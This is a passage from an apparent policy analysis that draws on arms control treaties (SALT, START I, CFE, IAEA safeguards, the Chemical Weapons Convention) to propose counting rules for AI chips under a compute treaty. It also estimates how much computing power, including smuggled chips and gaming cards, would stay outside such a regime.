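Under the 1922 treaty, a ship counted as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons to keep it out of the national carrier total. In 1930, the London conference's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* extended the definition to any warship built exclusively to carry and launch aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

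The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents has the same weakness as the cruiser rule, because it limits the size of each uncovered cluster but not the number of them. Owners would have good reason to buy up to the threshold. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to evade the rule, but a thousand laboratories could each buy 15 H100s without splitting a cluster. A national ceiling on data-centre chips outside monitored facilities would be the counterpart of the 1930 totals. Officials could enforce it without proving that the owners were working together.

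### Missiles that count by type

In the 1970s, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. *SALT II* (1979), a treaty between the two countries that never entered into force, therefore counted launchers by type. If a state had tested a type of launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every operational launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. In two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the negotiators counted by location instead and treated every silo as a multiple-warhead launcher, although some reportedly held single-warhead missiles.

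A treaty that limits new types of missile needs to define a type, or a state could avoid the limit by renaming its missiles. Under *SALT II*, an intercontinental missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5 per cent from those of tested missiles, or if it had a different number of stages or another kind of fuel.

START I followed in 1991. Its text, which the US State Department published as *START Treaty*, gives each missile type a number of warheads and limits each side to 6,000 in total. Every American Minuteman III counted as three, for example, whatever was actually on it. Other provisions prevented arguments about what was where:

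- A deployed launcher counted as containing a missile, even when it was empty.
- A land-based missile that crews had taken out of its silo but kept at the base still counted as being in the silo, so nobody counted it twice.
- If a state stored a missile in pieces, the first stage counted as the whole missile.
- A missile counted from the moment it left the factory, and a silo from 12 months after digging began at the latest.

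All four rules would suit chips. A treaty could give every chip type a fixed value in H100-equivalents, so an inspector could read a chip's label instead of testing it. A server with eight slots could count as eight chips even when some are away for repair, which would spare a large site thousands of changes to its register each year. The first-stage rule is a precedent for counting an unpackaged processor die as a finished chip.

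START I also had an answer to weapons that were more capable than their owner declared. A new missile type normally counted for the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. For most new types there was also a minimum:

minimum warheads = 40% of payload weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

A missile that could lift 2,000 kilograms and had flown with 150-kilogram warheads would therefore count as carrying at least five, even if its owner had never tested it with more than two. NVIDIA's H20 is a similar case because it reportedly uses the same die as the H100. If no chip could count for less than 40 per cent of the fastest product made from its die, an H20 would count as 0.4 H100-equivalents instead of 0.15. The Chinese order for 1.3 million H20s would then have counted as 520,000 H100-equivalents rather than about 200,000.

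The table applies these rules to an imaginary site.

| Hardware | Working capacity (H100-equivalents) | Attributed count |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server, all eight chips working | 8 | 8 |
| H100 server, three of eight chips away for repair | 5 | 8 |
| B200 server with four of eight slots filled | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Server with eight H20s | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 23.3 | 37.4 |

The attributed count is 60 per cent higher than the actual number, but two inspectors from rival states would reach the same figure in minutes. The owner could lower the count by filling the empty slots with chips from elsewhere or getting rid of the half-empty server.

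START I let states lower the number of warheads counted for an existing missile type, within limits, but often only if they fitted a new platform built to hold fewer warheads. A chip treaty could likewise lower a chip's counted value only for changes to its hardware, not for software limits. There is good reason to exclude software limits, since a driver released by mistake removed NVIDIA's limiter on the RTX 3060 within weeks.

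### Bombers, and counts that negotiators chose

The number of warheads a treaty attributes to a weapon need not be an estimate of the real number. START I counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, although SALT II had provided for up to 20 missiles on a B-52. It counted eight for each of the first 180 Soviet equivalents. A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. The usual justification is that bombers take hours to arrive and are poor weapons for a surprise attack, so both sides were content to favour them.

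The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which ran until February 2026, went further and counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. Sixty bombers able to carry 20 weapons each would have counted as 60 warheads under this rule, 600 under START I, and 1,200 if counted by capacity. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* objected that, because the treaty discounted bombers so heavily, it might not force any reduction in operational warheads, but neither government changed the rule.

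New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had assigned a set number to each missile type, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Counting actual warheads was possible because inspectors could visit the bases and check. However, an empty launch canister still generally counted as holding a missile.

A chip treaty could use both methods. Monitored facilities with permanent inspectors could report the actual contents of their racks, while attributed values would be enough for places that inspectors visit once a year. Discounts would be riskier. China might ask for a low value for chips designed to run models rather than train them, and chipmakers would then sell more of any chips the treaty undercounted.

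Negotiators sometimes left a borderline item out of the count. The Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire could arguably reach the United States by refuelling in the air, and the two sides could not agree whether it was a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union resolved this by giving assurances, outside the text of SALT II, that it would not extend the plane's range and would build no more than 30 a year. A limit on yearly production might also suit workstation cards, which are not clearly either gaming cards or data-centre chips.

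### The SS-19 and the undefined "heavy" missile

The best-known dispute over a missing definition came from *SALT I*, a 1972 interim agreement that prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones but did not define "heavy". The Soviet delegation had refused the definition the Americans proposed. On the day of signature, the American delegation therefore declared on its own that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest existing light missile.

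That missile was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres. Its replacement, the SS-19, was about 45 per cent bigger, at about 100 cubic metres, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The SS-19 still went into SS-11 silos.

The two sides had agreed to a limit on the silos themselves, whose dimensions could grow by no more than "10-15 percent". Even this was ambiguous. A silo is a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

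- 15 per cent deeper: 1.15, or 15 per cent more volume
- 15 per cent wider: 1.15² = 1.32, or 32 per cent more
- both: 1.15³ = 1.52, or 52 per cent more

The limit on silos stopped the Soviet Union from putting its largest missile, the SS-9, into SS-11 silos. But Sidney Graybeal, a former American representative on the commission that handled compliance, told a 1979 US Senate hearing that the limit did nothing about the SS-19 problem and that "no one should have dreamed that it solved it". He thought the Soviet side had refused a limit of about 70 cubic metres because it knew how big its new missile would be.

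The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise the matter until early 1975, because its analysts needed time to work out the missile's volume and its officials disagreed about how to proceed. The State Department concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, since the American declaration bound only the United States.

SALT II ended the dispute over the SS-19 by accepting it as a light missile. The treaty defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light missile deployed at signature, which was the SS-19. It also replaced the old silo rule with a single limit of 32 per cent on added volume. Senator John Glenn was still not satisfied, because the United States set the new threshold at 90,000 kilograms of launch weight and 3,600 kilograms of payload, and the Soviet side had not commented on either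 figure. Officials replied that the figures applied only to the next American missile.

The H100-equivalent avoids Glenn's problem because Scher and colleagues name a real chip and give its speed as a number. Other parts of their draft are closer to SALT I. The aim of sparing hobbyists and the suggestion that states watch sales above one H100-equivalent are in the accompanying notes. Unless the parties agreed to be bound by those notes, a state could ignore them as the Soviet Union ignored the American declaration. The silo rule also shows the risk of limiting the container instead of its contents, as a cap on a building's electricity or floor space would.

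### Armoured vehicles and their look-alikes

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited five classes of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. The parties together could keep up to 40,000 battle tanks, 40,000 artillery pieces, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 13,600 combat aircraft and 4,000 attack helicopters.

The definitions used features that an inspector could measure. A battle tank was a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. To stop states from avoiding the definition by building tanks on wheels, the drafters also included any future wheeled vehicle that met the other conditions.

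Armies also have many vehicles that share a body with a troop carrier but do another job, such as towing guns. The treaty listed these by model in a separate category, "look-alikes", and did not limit them. A look-alike had to differ physically from the troop carrier. For the Soviet MT-LB, the difference amounted to removing the seats along one side and welding in ammunition racks, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American commentary on the dispute described below. The vehicle could then no longer carry a full squad.

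Graphics cards would fit this scheme fairly well. A gaming card often uses the same processor as a workstation card, and a treaty could exempt models by name if each lacked something that large-scale AI work needs, such as a connector for fast links. But some workshops double an RTX 4090's memory, which shows how cheaply a card's limits can be removed. Exemptions would have to depend on differences that cost more to reverse than a covered chip costs to buy.

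The treaty's worst dispute was over whether equipment counted regardless of which organisation held it. The Soviet Union left more than 6,000 items out of the figures it provided at signature. Some belonged to the naval infantry, the coastal defence forces or the units guarding nuclear missiles, and Soviet officials maintained that the treaty did not apply to these organisations. Many of the items had only recently been transferred to them from the army. A corrected declaration in February 1991 still omitted almost 5,500. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet interpretation, and several, including the United States, delayed ratification.

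They settled in June 1991 without deciding who was right. In the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), a binding text outside the treaty, Moscow capped the disputed holdings and promised to make up for most of them with extra cuts:

| | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
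| Extra cuts promised | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Missile guards (left outside the limits) | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The extra cuts exactly matched the first two rows of the table, though 753 of the armoured vehicles only had to be converted into look-alikes. The missile guards kept their 1,701 troop carriers on condition that they had no other types of equipment covered by the limits. Under the statement, the limits would in future apply to all such equipment on land in the area "irrespective of assignment", apart from listed exceptions.

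Those three words would be useful in a chip treaty. If armies or intelligence agencies were exempt, governments could reassign chips to them on paper before the first inventory. Counting every chip, regardless of who holds it, removes that incentive. If a state insists on an exception, the treaty could follow the example of the missile guards by naming the organisation, fixing the number, and allowing only equipment that could not do much harm. A weapons laboratory, for example, might be allowed a fixed number of chips without fast links.

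### Significant quantities and small exemptions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to bombs. It plans these checks around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production.

A country may have hundreds of significant quantities under inspection, and amounts smaller than one are still subject to checks. Exemptions come from a separate provision of the agency's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, and the exempt amounts are much smaller for the most dangerous materials.

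| Material | Significant quantity | Most that a whole country can have exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1.1 kg of uranium |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 125 kg of uranium (5 kg of uranium-235) |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

The materials in the top three rows share a one-kilogram allowance, and the agreement counts each material toward it according to quality. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and less enriched uranium counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. At exactly 20 per cent, both formulas give 0.2 times the weight, so the count does not jump at the boundary.

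The MIRI draft uses 16 H100-equivalents as both the amount of hardware that concerns inspectors and the amount that owners may keep unmonitored. The IAEA sets these two amounts separately. A treaty could do the same by telling inspectors to concentrate on finding hidden clusters above about 100 H100-equivalents, where states have some hope of checking on one another, while still requiring owners to register smaller ones. It could also copy the smooth formula. Under the draft, servers at separate sites that aren't running a job together count as one cluster if their link runs at 26 gigabits per second, but as separate clusters if it runs at 24. A count that rose gradually with link speed would give owners less reason to stay just below the threshold.

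The IAEA's exemption also applies to a country's total, not to each building, so a state cannot exempt more material by spreading it across many sites. The exemption lapses for material that someone wants to process or store together with material under inspection.

Critics have long thought the significant quantity too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the official 8, and in 1995 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that 1 kilogram was more realistic. The agency kept the 8-kilogram figure, which governments were used to and which determines how many inspections it has to pay for. A threshold for AI chips could easily become just as hard to change, although the evidence behind it is much weaker.

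Small amounts can also matter for research. In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds without reporting them. This was only 0.13 of an "effective kilogram" under the IAEA's weighting for inspections, but when the agency learned of the import in 2003, it noted that the amount was enough to matter for nuclear research. Similarly, the owner of 16 H100s would need two years for a banned training run but could test a new training method in a week.

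**Small quantities protocols** suspend most inspection duties for countries with almost no nuclear material. About 100 countries have one. Under the original version, from the 1970s, a country did not have to give the IAEA an initial inventory, and inspectors could not normally visit, so nobody could check that the country qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board restored both duties, but the change applied only to countries that accepted it. Saudi Arabia kept the old version while it was building a research reactor and asked to give it up only in 2024. Most countries have few AI chips, and a chip treaty could offer them a similar arrangement if it required an initial inventory and allowed inspectors to visit from the start.

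### Chemicals with a lawful use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for chips, because many of the substances it covers have ordinary uses and belong to private companies. It sorts the most relevant ones into three lists, called schedules, and sets different thresholds for reporting and for inspection.

| Group | A site must declare yearly amounts above | Routine inspections can follow above |
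|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (weapons with almost no civilian use) | 100 g, for medical and research laboratories | Any declared amount |
| Schedule 2 (some civilian uses) | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (large-scale industrial uses) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country may have more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, whatever the purpose. Schedules 2 and 3 each set one threshold for declarations and a higher one for inspections, so companies between the two file declarations but don't have to expect inspections. A chip treaty could put data-centre chips, workstation cards and gaming cards on separate schedules, with declarations starting at 16 H100-equivalents for data-centre chips and several hundred for gaming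 cards.

Under Schedule 2, a site must make a declaration if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one. The same rule for AI chips would cover owners who sell a server just before the treaty takes effect. A laboratory that had 24 H100s at some point in the past three years would still have to declare even if it now had 16, and officials would not have to determine why it sold the rest.

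Many products contain a little of a listed chemical, so the convention also needed limits on concentration. States agreed fairly early that companies need not declare mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of the less toxic Schedule 2 chemicals. They argued until 2009 about the limit for the more toxic Schedule 2 chemicals, and in the meantime countries applied different limits to the same industry. They then exempted mixtures containing up to 1 per cent of these chemicals, and up to 10 per cent if the yearly amount was below the inspection threshold. The performance density limit in American export controls, which helps exclude ordinary server processors, is also a kind of concentration limit.

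The schedules determine what companies report, but the convention defines chemical weapons separately, through the **general purpose criterion**. Under this criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies need it, yet its use in attacks in Syria broke the convention. The nerve agent that poisoned five people in and around Salisbury, England, in 2018 was also not on any schedule at the time.

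A similar clause in a chip treaty would cover any hardware, however slow or unfamiliar, that someone uses or assembles for banned training, so makers could not evade the treaty by inventing a processor that fits no definition. Intent is hard to prove, but the wording about type and quantity helps, because inspectors could ask, for example, why a dental practice has 40 fast graphics cards. The treaty would still require a numerical threshold, because inspectors need to know where to look before they can ask anyone about purposes.

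### Where the comparison fails

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. The CFE limits on five classes of weapons totalled 157,600 items across two military alliances. By contrast, three Chinese companies ordered three million of a single NVIDIA workstation card. Serial numbers and type labels still work at that scale, but counting every item does not. Chips are also small enough to post, and an owner is more likely to lose track of a chip than a tank.

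START I counted an empty silo as full, but governments own their missiles, so the burden fell on a state that had agreed to the rule. If a treaty on AI chips counted half-empty servers as full, a company might have to move its servers to a monitored facility or stop using them, even though it never agreed to the treaty. The company would probably go to court, and in many countries it could win compensation. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can inspect private industry, but on a modest scale. In a normal year, its inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to them.

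Assigning a fixed value to each type works only if types change slowly. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and remains in service, whereas NVIDIA went from the H100 to the Rubin, with 8.8 times the TPP, in about four years. *SALT II* allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile, but officials under a chip treaty would have to assign values to dozens of new models a year and revise the treaty's thresholds. Better software can also make the same chip more useful after an inspector has recorded it.

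An AI chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like nuclear material, because a cluster can start another training run after finishing one, while plutonium is used up in a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited both the machines and their product. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched material. The MIRI draft similarly limits both clusters and training runs. However, inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium in its tanks, whereas a training run produces a file that is easy to copy.

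Chips differ most from the items in arms control treaties because they can be networked. A treaty can assign each missile a fixed value and add up the results, since missiles don't combine into a larger missile. The value of a group of chips depends on how they are connected, and their owner can change that in an afternoon without moving them. Arms control has nothing quite like the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster. The closest equivalents are two IAEA provisions, one that caps the total material a country can have exempted and one that ends an exemption when someone brings exempted materials together. However, uranium has to be physically transported before it can be combined.

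## How much computing power would stay outside the regime

Some computing power would stay outside monitored facilities because the coverage rule exempts it, and some because owners break the rule. Nobody has counted either amount. Estimating the total requires combining other figures, starting with the number of AI chips in the world, and several of these figures are little better than guesses.

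### The world's stock of AI chips

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, because it gives 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the stock.

Epoch AI found that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate, the accumulated stock grows at about the same rate, so the total at the end of 2026 should be between 38 and 55 million. Fifty million is a reasonable round figure, and it would mean that the world added about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million of those 8 million. That would give Google a quarter of the market,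 which is plausible because NVIDIA accounts for over 60 per cent of total capacity and Google and Amazon for much of the rest.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers, starts in 2022 at the earliest, leaves out gaming cards and does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. Most of its estimates for individual chips have a 90 per cent interval that spans a factor of two. An error of only 2 per cent in the world total would be a million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

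### Clusters below the threshold

The next step is to work out how much of the stock is in small clusters. Cluster sizes seem to follow something like a Pareto distribution, a pattern that economists first described in personal wealth. Each time the size rises tenfold, the number of clusters above that size falls by the same factor:

share of clusters larger than x = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest size and α is an exponent that sets how fast large clusters become rare. With an exponent of 0.8, clusters ten times as large are about six times as rare. With 0.6 they are only four times as rare, so more of the total capacity is at the top. If the largest cluster has size M, the share of all capacity in clusters smaller than T is:

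(T^(1−α) − m^(1−α)) ÷ (M^(1−α) − m^(1−α))

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, when a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents opened. At that rate, the largest would have about 1.6 million by the end of 2026. The table assumes that clusters range from 1 to 1 million H100-equivalents and that the world total is 50 million. The maximum is set at 1 million to avoid understating the share in small clusters. A maximum of 1.6 million would make each share about 10 to 17 per cent smaller.

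| Clusters below | Share of capacity, exponent 0.6 | Amount (millions) | Share of capacity, exponent 0.8 | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 0.8% | 0.4 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.1% | 1.1 | 10% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 3.0 | 20% | 10 |

The data on large systems come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiles public information on about 500 of them. Scher and colleagues use these data to argue that their phased schedule would register most of the world's chips quickly. The formula supports their claim. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which the authorities would reach on the first day, would hold 64 to 84 per cent of all capacity, and sites above 1,000 would hold 80 to 94 per cent.

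The same data are of very little use for estimating the number of small clusters. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if it had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance when it opened. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cut-off was about 2,000 H100s, or 125 times the MIRI draft's threshold. Two curves can fit the data equally well above 2,000 H100s and differ sixfold below 16, as those for the two exponents in the table do.

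The sample is also uneven. It covers about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs but only about a tenth of the capacity of all AI chips ever made, so it probably overstates the share of computing power in large clusters. Its main sources are company announcements and supercomputer rankings, which rarely cover very small installations. Coverage of China is weaker still, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

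The number of H100-equivalents in sets below 16 is probably nearer the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 2.5 million, judging by ownership figures and chip prices. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An exponent of 1 would put half of all capacity in clusters below 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with everyone else owning only 29 per cent. Even 0.8 looks high, since it would put 20 per cent in those clusters, and the 29 per cent also has to include large Chinese companies, xAI and specialised cloud firms. At the H100's 2025 price, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would have cost $75 billion, a great deal for laboratories and small firms to have spent.

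Some owners just above the threshold will never report their clusters. Clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would hold 0.7 to 2.6 million in total. If a tenth of that stayed hidden, it would add roughly 0.1 to 0.3 million to the computing power outside the regime.

### Gaming cards

Commonly reported market estimates put shipments of desktop graphics cards at around 35 million in a typical year, or about 175 million over five years. An RTX 5070 counts as 0.12 H100-equivalents, and many cheaper cards count as about half that. At 0.06 to 0.14 each, five years of shipments total 10 to 25 million H100-equivalents, excluding laptops. Households may therefore own a fifth to a half as much computing power as all the world's AI data centres.

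Hardly any of the computing power left outside the regime could serve a single project. The Chinese stockpile that IAPS thought possible might hold 300,000 to 2 million cards. If each were as fast as an RTX 4090, together they would equal 100,000 to 700,000 H100s, or perhaps a third of that for training large models.

### Older chips and chips in transit

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about a million A100s and A800s and about a million H100s and H800s between February 2022 and the end of 2023. Together they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than 3 per cent of the 2026 stock. Many are presumably still in the data centres that first bought them. Others have gone to resellers, storerooms and smaller firms. If these make up a tenth to a third of the total, they amount to between 0.1 and 0.5 million H100-equivalents, some of which are already counted in the small clusters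 above.

Far more chips are in transit at any moment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and installation. With sales of perhaps 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter by late 2026, a one-month delay would leave more than 3 million uninstalled. Sellers and buyers have paperwork for nearly all of them, so they should not stay outside the regime for long. But none would be in a cluster that anyone could inspect on the day the agreement began, and if 1 per cent went missing, that would be more than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

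### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues cite a range of 100,000 to a million H100s smuggled into China, and newer estimates are near or above the top of it. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- **Diversion.** Court cases and press investigations describe chips worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI adjusted this for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody caught, with a median guess that about a quarter comes to light. The result is 530,000.
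- **Resale.** Reporters have found dozens of vendors of banned chips in China. Multiplying the likely number of vendors by their likely sales, and adding chips that never pass through a vendor, gives 700,000.

The methods' agreement is encouraging, but the diversion estimate depends heavily on two cases. Alleged diversions by employees of the server maker Supermicro and by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up almost nine-tenths of the documented total. Grunewald (2026) describes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* how the Megaspeed case has since become less clear. NVIDIA could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in a 2025 audit, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without that case, the documented total would fall to about 171,000.

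The research firm SemiAnalysis has a larger and more recent figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up in China. The total excludes chips that NVIDIA designed to comply with US rules, as *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) had explained in November.

The number of chips that the gigawatt figure represents depends on the chip model and what the power covers. If the figure covers whole data centres full of H100s, including cooling, it represents about 1.1 million H100s. If it covers only the chips' own power and all of them are B200s, it represents 1.5 million chips, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* also gives 1.5 million chips as the upper limit.

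Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is public. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, more than ordinary servers would, and Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip B200 server, $11 billion would buy about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives nearly 1.2 million, close to the lower conversion.

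Some smuggled chips would come under a treaty. Selling them is legal within China, so many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where Chinese officials could find and declare them. But American records do not show where these chips are, so the United States could not tell whether China had declared them all. If between a tenth and a half went undeclared, 0.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents would remain outside the treaty.

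### Hidden facilities and states outside the agreement

A government could supply a secret data centre with smuggled chips, or with chips that it makes itself or buys lawfully and then leaves off its register. Outsiders would find it hard to notice that Chinese-made chips were missing from the register, since Epoch AI's production estimates for one Huawei chip in early 2024 range from 6,250 to 25,000 a quarter.

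The United States could hide more AI computing power than China because it has more. By Epoch AI's count, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Out of a total of 50 million H100-equivalents, that is 36 million in the United States and 5 million in China. The United States could hide 360,000 H100-equivalents by withholding 1 per cent of its chips, while China would have to withhold more than 7 per cent to hide as many. No public evidence shows that either country has a hidden stock, so a fair range for both together is zero to 0.6 million H100-equivalents.

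Intelligence agencies can find large secret projects. In 2009, Western governments exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, before it had started operating. They would have less time to find a secret data centre, because a cluster of 250,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned training run in a little over an hour. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips, a cluster that size would draw about 70 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large aluminium smelter uses.

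States that refuse to join would also keep some computing power outside the regime. About 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or 9 million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China, but American companies own much of it and would have to follow American law. If the states that refused had up to 5 per cent of the world's stock, they would keep up to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, though a treaty that denied them new chips would stop that amount from growing.

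### Adding up the parts

The table gives the ranges in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column is a rougher judgement of how much computing power a single secret project could bring together.

| Source | Outside the regime | Within reach of one project |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful sets of up to 16 | 0.4–2.5 | Under 0.01 |
| Unreported clusters of 16 to 100 | 0.1–0.3 | Under 0.01 |
| Older and loose chips | 0.1–0.5 | 0.01–0.1 |
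| Smuggled chips left off the register | 0.1–1.7 | 0.1–1.7 |
| Other chips that states withhold | 0–0.6 | 0–0.4 |
| States outside the agreement | 0–2.5 | 0–1 |
| **Total without gaming cards** | **0.7–8.1** | |
| Gaming cards | 10–25 | 0.1–0.7 |

A middle guess for the total, excluding gaming cards, is around 2.5 million, or 5 per cent of the world's stock. The high estimates are unlikely to all be correct together, and some rows overlap.

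Gaming cards account for most of the total and most of its uncertainty, but they have little effect on the size of the largest secret project. The uncertainty about that project's size comes mostly from smuggled chips, which have the widest range in the last column and which a government could concentrate in a few buildings.

### Why the amount matters more than the share

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips. Out of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 750,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI was using fewer than that, 615,000, in December 2025. Even 1 per cent, or 500,000, would be more than all the data-centre chips that NVIDIA sold from February to December 2022.

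A training run needs a certain number of operations, regardless of how much computing power the rest of the world has. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three operation totals under the MIRI draft's assumptions, which are 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed. The last total is the number of operations used in the largest known training run.

| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Strict Threshold (10^24) | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
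|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 23 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2.3 days | 2 months |
| 750,000 | 22 minutes | 7.5 hours | 8 days |

Whether a regime works depends partly on how concentrated the uncovered chips are. A regime covering 99 per cent of the world's chips could still fail if the last 1 per cent were in one place, while 90 per cent coverage could be enough if the rest were spread across millions of homes.

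### Why scattered chips are worth less than their sum

The average lawful set below 16 would have only three or four H100-equivalents, and its owner would need eight to ten years to reach the Strict Threshold alone. To go faster, owners would have to work together. Training methods such as DiLoCo make this possible, but splitting a run among eight groups costs a factor of 1.5 in computation. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, it is roughly the number of groups raised to the power 0.195:

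| Sets of 16 H100s | H100s in total | Worth in one data centre | Time to the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 2 years |
| 8 | 128 | 85 | 4.5 months |
| 100 | 1,600 | 650 | 18 days |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 27,000 | 11 hours |

The loss offers little protection, because a hundred owners acting together could still do a banned run in under three weeks. This is unlikely because someone would have to recruit all hundred without any of them revealing the plan.

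Memory is a tighter constraint on scattered chips. In the simplest of these methods, each set of chips has to hold a whole copy of the model, and 16 H100s have enough memory to train a model of about 80 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, the best model size for a run of 10^24 FLOP is about 90 billion parameters, which nearly fits. For a run the size of Grok 4's, it would be about 2 trillion, roughly 25 times what 16 H100s can hold. Small sets working together could exceed the draft's limit, but they would struggle to match frontier training runs.

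### What a census could find

A census of AI chips could begin with the five designers that sell the large majority of them and the five owners that hold about 71 per cent of the computing capacity. Comparing these companies' records would show within weeks where most of the world's AI chips are, and would replace estimates that are uncertain by a factor of two with lists of serial numbers.

The remaining chips would take longer to find. When NVIDIA audited a single customer, Megaspeed, it was looking for at least 136,000 of its own products and at first found only 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that NVIDIA said it had visited told reporters they did not have the company's servers.

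Trade records can also mislead. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A census would need buyers and sellers to record each sale under the same rule.

Nuclear inspectors have long experience with totals that do not match. At plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, they calculate the **material unaccounted for**:

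opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

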